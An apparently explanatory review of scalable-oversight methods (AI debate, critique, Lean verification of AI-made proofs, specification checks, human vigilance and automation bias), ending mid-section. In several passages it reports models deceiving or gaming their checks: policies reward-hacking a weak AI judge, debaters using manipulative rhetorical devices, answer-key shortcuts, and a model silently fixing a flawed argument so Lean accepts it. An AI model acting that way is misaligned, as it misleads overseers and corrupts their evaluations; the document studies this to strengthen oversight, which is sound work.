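In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A judge who can't find the flaw in a wrong answer may still recognize it once someone points it out, and the opposing model has an incentive to do so. The method depends on false claims being easier to refute than to defend.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical.

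In every session, the participant first judged the claim true or false and stated their confidence. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite sides, citing sources. In each of three rounds, the copies spoke in turn, and the participant could then question either one. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side, answered the participant's questions and presented its final evidence. The participant then gave a final judgment.

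Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Participants with mainstream views benefited most from debate. Consultants talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, while debaters did so in 8.6%. Among skeptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy could have been due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten technologies, and about half started with a false belief about the relevant technology. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would probably also misjudge a statement about American policy toward them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each statement, taking three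 turns each of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose significantly among people who read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not change significantly in the consultancy group, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. If so, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

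People who were more confident tended to be more accurate. After reading a debate, and before any group discussion, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time. When several people's judgments were combined, with more weight given to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges. Group discussion did not improve on people's individual judgments.

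Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with debate, though not significantly.

### What debate has to beat

Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant argues for a randomly chosen side, because nobody would choose to rely on a model that is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, so the better the model is, the more often a judge it persuades will be right.

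The breakdown of results in Rahman and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the difference. Participants ended up with the right answer in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of the others. In other words, they had a detection rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If these rates stayed the same, and debate stayed at 70%, a model that chose its own answers would give these results:

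| Accuracy of the model's own answers | Accepting the answer | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate is clearly the best option in the first row and the worst in the last. Its true figures could be better, because a better model might also argue the true side better. People might also trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

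To compare debate properly with deferring to the model, a study would need the model's own answers to the same questions, using the same sources. It would also need to report how often debate led people to reject right answers and wrong ones, and to repeat the test on the same questions with increasingly accurate models. Earlier studies made part of this comparison. In Recchia's preliminary experiment, one-turn debates brought people roughly level with the model. A pair of opposing write-ups did not significantly help Google DeepMind's raters.

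In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people would have scored much higher by deferring to an AI judge. Five AI judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all weaker than the model that did the debating, scored between 84% and 93% before seeing any debate, while people scored 57.6% after seeing one. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them, but errors in the answers are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points.

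There is still a case for debate, whose supporters worry mainly about models that have learned to mislead people, perhaps because persuasion earned them higher rewards. A model's accuracy on factual questions with known answers is weak evidence that it can be trusted when it could gain by deceiving the judge. Deferring to the model would not protect the judge then, but an opponent might expose the deception. These experiments did not test whether one would, because the researchers assigned the debaters their sides.

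### Persuasive tricks inside a debate

Hearing an opposing argument may not be enough if judges respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and were not allowed to invent evidence. After an ordinary debate, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices: anchoring (exploiting the undue weight people give to whatever comes first), logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length.

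On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the one using a device would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side using the device and moved none away, so the average device would probably have a smaller effect than the kept debates show. But training a model against an AI judge also keeps whatever works, so these debates may be a reasonable guide to what training would produce. Only one side used a device in the experiment. Two models trained to win would presumably both learn to use them, and some of the effect might cancel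 out.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order appears to have had a much larger effect than the devices. However, the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories every time, so those stories may have been easier to judge.

Recognizing the manipulation seemed to help. About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterward which side was biased, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because people who spot a decisive clue are more likely to mention it. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. Judges would then use the debate to find what needs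 checking rather than to score the two sides.

### Arguments for and against one answer

A single model can also generate arguments for and against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers that were right half the time. The participants had finished high school but generally could not solve the problems. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. For four of the groups, the table gives rates calculated from the published accuracy figures, along with the model accuracy above which deference would do better.

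| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Deference better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 47% | 39% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 62% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 45% | 24% | 65% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 62% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. People rejected more wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than with any other display, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this display genuinely improved people's judgment. But overall accuracy was the same, 60.4%, when people saw the model's written reasoning. That display would do slightly better with a more accurate model because it led people to reject fewer right answers. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain. None of the displays would have improved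 on a model that was right more than about two thirds of the time.

### When a critique helps

A critic that looks for mistakes in one answer is simpler than a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this setup with AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The comparison was with open consultancy, where a consultant chooses which answer to defend.

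The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong models with weaker judges. In those pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and judges did much less of their own checking when they had a critic. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique.

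If a critic has to be more accurate than the human judge to help, the judge might do just as well by accepting the critic's verdict. To do better than the critic, the judge must recognize some of its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compared people's accuracy with that of the small model they were checking, Qwen2.5-7B, on math questions from China's college entrance exam. People judging the model's answers were right 53.1% of the time, while the answers themselves were right 46.1% of the time. People judging the model's critiques of answers were right 56.3% of the time, about 9 points more than the critiques alone (47.7%). The percentages look like fractions of 128, a sample small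 enough for a gap of this size to be partly luck. The model was also wrong about half the time, which left people many errors to correct, so the result does not show that they could improve on a critic that was right 95% of the time.

A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on math problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

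In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, against right answers as well as wrong ones. They stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Human checkers face a similar problem, because a long list of objections is weak evidence against an answer if the critic would have produced one anyway. It is safer to ask the critic for its strongest objection and check that one carefully.

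### People and AI critics find different flaws

In scientific reviewing, people and AI systems seldom make the same criticism, and they tend to concentrate on different kinds of flaw. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people wrote 39% of all comments on a set of papers but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. AI reviewers wrote most of the comments on specific claims, experiments and formal mathematics. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* said an AI comment raised a major issue that none of the human reviewers had mentioned. Another found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human reviews contained points "that can only come from years of experience".

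Reading an AI's critique first may make people less likely to notice anything it doesn't mention. In a small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but the similar scores could mean the critique had anchored them. If so, their agreement would be little better as evidence than one person's opinion. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down their judgment before they open the critique, then changing it only where the critique identifies a flaw they can confirm.

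## Checking what was asked when a machine can check the rest

Some outputs can be checked directly, so the checker doesn't have to weigh arguments about them. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. Under the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A checker can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and then substituting two different points that the map sends to the same place, which makes the map impossible to undo.

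Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that a check in Lean, a programming language for proofs, was finished by the time he woke up.

A test like this catches every error and raises no false alarms, so it improves on deferring to the model as long as the model makes any mistakes. But the arithmetic needs no human skill. The person's remaining job is the specification, the exact statement of what the output was supposed to do or prove.

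### Tests that cover part of what someone wants

A proposed key to a ciphered letter passes the test if it turns the whole text into sensible language. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. By the usual estimate of how predictable English is, a wrong key has around a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of turning 50 letters into readable English, so an accidental solution is practically impossible. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

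The test is weaker for some parts of a letter than others. In a code that gives every name its own number, a number that occurs only once could stand for any name that fits the sentence. A historian who wants to know that name needs other evidence, even if the rest of the letter reads well.

Hobbyists who use AI to rebuild the source code of old video games have a similar test. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original. If the rebuilt code compiles to exactly the same program, it behaves the same way. But someone who wants to modify the game also needs to understand the code, and code can pass the comparison even if every name in it is meaningless.

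Some disproofs don't include an example to test. Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture was about how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as the number of points increases without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. OpenAI's disproof therefore had to be a general argument, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A proof checker such as Lean can also check such arguments mechanically.

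### What Lean guarantees

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that such proofs are easy to check because every step has only one interpretation and every part states what it assumes and concludes. A program can therefore check each part separately, and in Lean a small program called the kernel does this. The kernel rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds, which is why the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writing proofs hallucinates nonsense.

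Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and filled about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines.

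If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may still differ from what its author meant. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

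Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would probably come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes:

*for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that p and q are prime and p + q = n.*

Now suppose someone writes this instead:

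*for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n.*

Choosing 4 for both *p* and *q* proves the second statement in one line. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept this proof of a statement that looks very much like Goldbach's conjecture.

A reader can expose the mistake without proving anything, by testing the statement on a case where the intended claim is false. If the statement is still true in that case, it does not express the intended claim. For example, 11 is not the sum of two primes, so if the reader deletes the word "even", the statement should be false for 11. The weak statement still holds for 11, again by choosing 4 and 4.

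Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. According to Xena, its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many errors, since a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition loose enough to include groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove.

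### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of ½. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of the primes.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading one would take about four working years. The people who checked the proof within a day instead worked through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*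 (2026) gives their answers:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement |
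| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof |

Only the first question required people to understand the mathematics, and they had settled it in advance. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. A version restricted to points with real part above 1 would have been trivial by comparison, because mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that the function has no zeros there.

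The other checks mostly ruled out ways of making a proof look valid when it isn't. Lean lets an author declare extra axioms, so an author could declare the theorem itself as one. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that all 175,187 modules compiled.

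Independent checkers were necessary because Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made the editor show blue checkmarks beside a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. The separate checkers examined an exported copy of the proof rather than relying on those checkmarks. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result if standard set theory is consistent.

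Alpöge's release also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions and whose formal statements were partly new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks these statements by removing one clause at a time and seeing which extra cases they would then include. In two of them, for example, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would include zeros that don't have a real part of ½, making the statement false. This is the same technique as trying 11 in the bad version of Goldbach's conjecture, and it takes some mathematics, but far less than the proof did.

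### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean file can be correct and still prove something other than its paper's main theorem. Of the mathematics papers in OpenAI's October release, 290 came with Lean code. Xena estimates that about 38 of these files do not even state their paper's main theorem. The file for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that this file proves the main theorem, but a reader could easily assume it does.

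Someone who assumed that every file proved its paper's main theorem would be wrong about 13% of the time. A reader who checked the files would make fewer errors only if they flagged mismatched files at more than 6.6 times the rate of matching ones. Buzzard says that comparing the statements is typically easy for a Lean expert, so an expert could probably do this. A random sample of 22 files would have at least a 95% chance of including a mismatch.

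A machine check of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The argument, meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

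They found similar differences in a much larger case. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, and that another estimate has a completely different proof in Lean. They conclude that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. These differences matter most to people who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results.

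People also have to read the theorem itself carefully. OpenAI's September result allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. The official prize problem permits this, but someone who wants to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself needs a different theorem. Torres reports that in November, Tao described a proof for the unforced equations as readable but incomplete.

Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP released by Anthropic and OpenAI both came with Lean versions. The proofs show that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix can't be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The more famous P ≠ NP problem concerns every kind of efficient computer program, so a reader who confused the two would misunderstand what Lean had checked.

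Models can borrow part of the method for written proofs that have no formal version. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite a proof as separate pieces, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check each piece. In one case this exposed a step that had changed "the set can't contain both *d* and −*d*" into "all nonzero members of the set have the same sign". The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. On research papers with known errors, checking in pieces found more of the errors than having a model check the whole proof at once, but there is no kernel to guarantee the verdicts.

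### Reading a guarantee about software

Proofs about programs have a specification too, and it is often narrower than their users expect. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs concern small test programs that call parts of each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main conditions. A user can read each one by asking what falls outside it:

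| Condition | What falls outside it |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs, built from 123 libraries | Parts of a library that no test program calls |
| One thread at a time | Errors that arise when several threads change the same data |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger files |
| A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | The same library compiled for a different processor, and mistakes in the model |
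| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check | Wrong results |

The last row is probably the easiest to overlook. An image library could turn every photograph upside down without violating the guarantee. But for the errors it does cover, the proof covers far more inputs than testing can. There are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte inputs, and a computer trying a billion every second would need 585 years to test them all. The proof covers all of these and every longer input up to the limit.

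Such guarantees seem to hold up well within their limits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a version of the compression program zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. According to the results quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself but exposed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. The checker knew where to look because they knew where the proofs' coverage ended.

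A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), one side in a dispute between companies, found an error in another project's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. One function has to multiply a number by 3,329, divide by a power of two and round to the nearest whole number. To round, the specification added 1,664 before every division, but the right amount depends on the divisor. If the number is 1 and the divisor is 16, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. Code proven to match this specification would have had the same error.

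Anyone who can do the arithmetic can confirm this error with both documents open. This is a form of source tracing, with the standard as the source. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, which is attractive given how much code models now write. But reviewers would then have to check the specification, since a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves.

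### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Many tests check an answer but not how the model reached it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for solutions that got the right answer by guessing, searching or trying a few cases when the problem called for a derivation. These made up 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at international olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult questions written by experts. Depending on the model, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct.

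These figures come from AI judges. When Ren and colleagues checked the judges against specialists' labels on 300 solutions, the judges had found only 61% of the shortcuts the specialists identified, so the true rates are probably higher. But only one specialist labeled each solution, and what counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of opinion.

In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes nearby until the product matched. The answer is certainly right, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. Ren and colleagues still count the method as a shortcut, because the problem was meant to test number theory. Someone who needed the six primes should accept the answer, but it is very little evidence that the model could handle harder problems in number theory.

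Other shortcuts leave the answer in doubt. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed a candidate and checked it. If other candidates might also fit the stated conditions, the check doesn't show that this one is the right answer. Both models get full marks when graded against an answer key, so their grades don't reveal this difference.

Telling models not to take shortcuts made them take fewer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest instruction reduced shortcuts from about 19% of correct answers to about 6%. With that instruction, models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems, and the share they answered correctly fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share they answered correctly with a proper derivation fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction is worth using when a user needs to rely on the reasoning, but not when the user can test each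 answer anyway.

Programs can pass their tests in much the same way. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that identifies leap years and tests it on 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass, but it will wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year. Training can make this worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, people accepted many more of its wrong programs.

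Code that is right for every input may still not be what a project needs. If the project already has a calendar function, a second one would give the maintainers two pieces of code to keep consistent, so they could reasonably reject it. They could add "use the existing calendar functions" to the next request, but only after noticing that they cared about this.

### Finding out what someone wants

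People often can't write down in advance everything they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the February 2026 study in which non-experts check a list of requirements instead of the finished software, tries to draw this out through small questions. The system divides a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics. For each topic, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or says that they don't know or don't care. The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes the full list of requirements.

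The researchers tested this on 37 websites. For each one, a language model wrote a detailed list of requirements based on a real site, and another model played a non-expert user who had that list in mind. The score was the share of the hidden requirements that appeared in the final document:

| Model writing the document | No questions | Open conversation | Small structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
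| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Small questions worked best for all three models, while open conversation did worse than no questions for two of them. How the system asks therefore seems to matter more than whether it asks. An AI judge's score for the finished websites also rose, from 33.8% to 65.6%. But even the best document missed a third of the requirements, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only about 2 points over asking nothing.

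The results are hard to apply to people because the users were simulated. Each one started with a complete list of wishes, whereas a real person may discover what they want only when they see the options. The hidden lists were also probably more typical than most people's wishes, because a language model wrote them.

### Will people still be needed for specifications?

Models can also take over stating and reading specifications, and they already do much of both. AI wrote the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier-Stokes estimate, it found the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in under four minutes, although they had told it which lemma to examine. Comparing two statements for differences in meaning is a task with right answers, and models will probably become better at it than most people.

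Models can also anticipate much of what people want. Given only a one-line request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 anticipated about 60% of the hidden requirements. Later models will probably anticipate more, so the user's answers will add less information.

The user's advantage is greatest for information that only they have. A model can't work out from a one-line request that the recipe site is for a grandmother with poor eyesight. As with the cracked levee, this knowledge keeps its value as models improve, but the user has to realize it is relevant, and good questions from the model can help.

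Asking users to approve a specification can help or hurt, depending on what happens when they object. Suppose 98% of a model's specifications are right, and users object to half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, which they misread. Out of 10,000 specifications, they object to 100 that are wrong and 980 that are right. Rejecting all of these would do far more harm than good. If the model instead asks users what they meant, and this fixes 90% of the wrong specifications and preserves 95% of the right ones, then 90 improve and 49 get worse. If 99% of the specifications were right to begin with, the same check would do slightly more harm than good unless users misread less often.

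Users misread less when they can judge examples instead of formal statements. A person who can't read Lean can still say that 11 should not count as the sum of two primes, and a shop owner who can't read code can say whether a customer should get a refund after 31 days. The model can search for cases where two versions of a specification give different results, and the person can say which result they want. For the review of flood defenses, one such case might be a higher levee that protects the town but floods the farms downstream. The editor may not have realized the review needed to address this until the question came up.

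## Keeping checkers able to catch rare errors

Most of the calculations so far kept the checker's detection rate fixed while the model improved. In practice, a better model can make its checkers worse. People miss more errors when errors are rare, they come to trust a system that is usually right, and they may lose skills they no longer use.

### Missing what rarely appears

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated airport baggage for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The frequency of each kind of target matters too. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared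 more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker who regularly finds wrong dates might therefore still overlook a kind of error that almost never occurs.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People wanted much more evidence before they reported a target (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. Professionals such as radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices.

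This shift is partly sensible, because the best threshold for rejecting an answer rises as errors become rarer. It causes trouble mainly when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in screening for tumors or bombs.

Other research suggests simpler causes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention. Letting checkers reopen a decision can address haste, and shorter sessions may help with drifting attention, but neither would necessarily lower a threshold that has become too high.

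### A test with simulated AI

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same problem affects people who check AI. Participants had to say whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes. A blue box marked the shape that a supposed AI system had identified as a T. The researchers simulated the system, so they could vary its accuracy from 50% to 95% without changing the task.

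Their published figures allow a comparison with simply accepting the system's answers. Doing so would have been right more often than the boxes were, because a box around the wrong shape still gives the right answer if there is a T elsewhere in the image.

| Boxes correct | Accepting the system's answer | People using the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | +20 points |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | +11 points |
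| 80% | 87% | 93% | +6 points |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | +3 points |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | about 0 |

People made fewer mistakes overall with a better system, but they improved less on its results, mostly because there were fewer errors to catch. They also seemed to become less careful. When the accuracy of the boxes rose from 80% to 90%, the share of boxes participants rejected in images that contained no T fell from 97% to 89%, and the share of unmarked Ts they found fell from 67% to 52%.

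Later experiments by Matzen and colleagues gave mixed results. In one, people rejected false boxes less often when the system was 70% accurate than when it was more accurate. The evidence that accuracy alone makes people careless is therefore weaker than the evidence that people miss rare targets. Participants also got no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that rarity has a smaller effect when people get no feedback.

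*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not when individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. If three people each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. If a single objection triggers a second look, the group misses about 22%, but false alarms also rise.

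### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

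| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. These figures compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with accuracy in unaided reading, so part of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a good screening system's would be.

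*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided.

Real clinics may differ. In the randomized trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a mistake.

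Programmers can also be too trusting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

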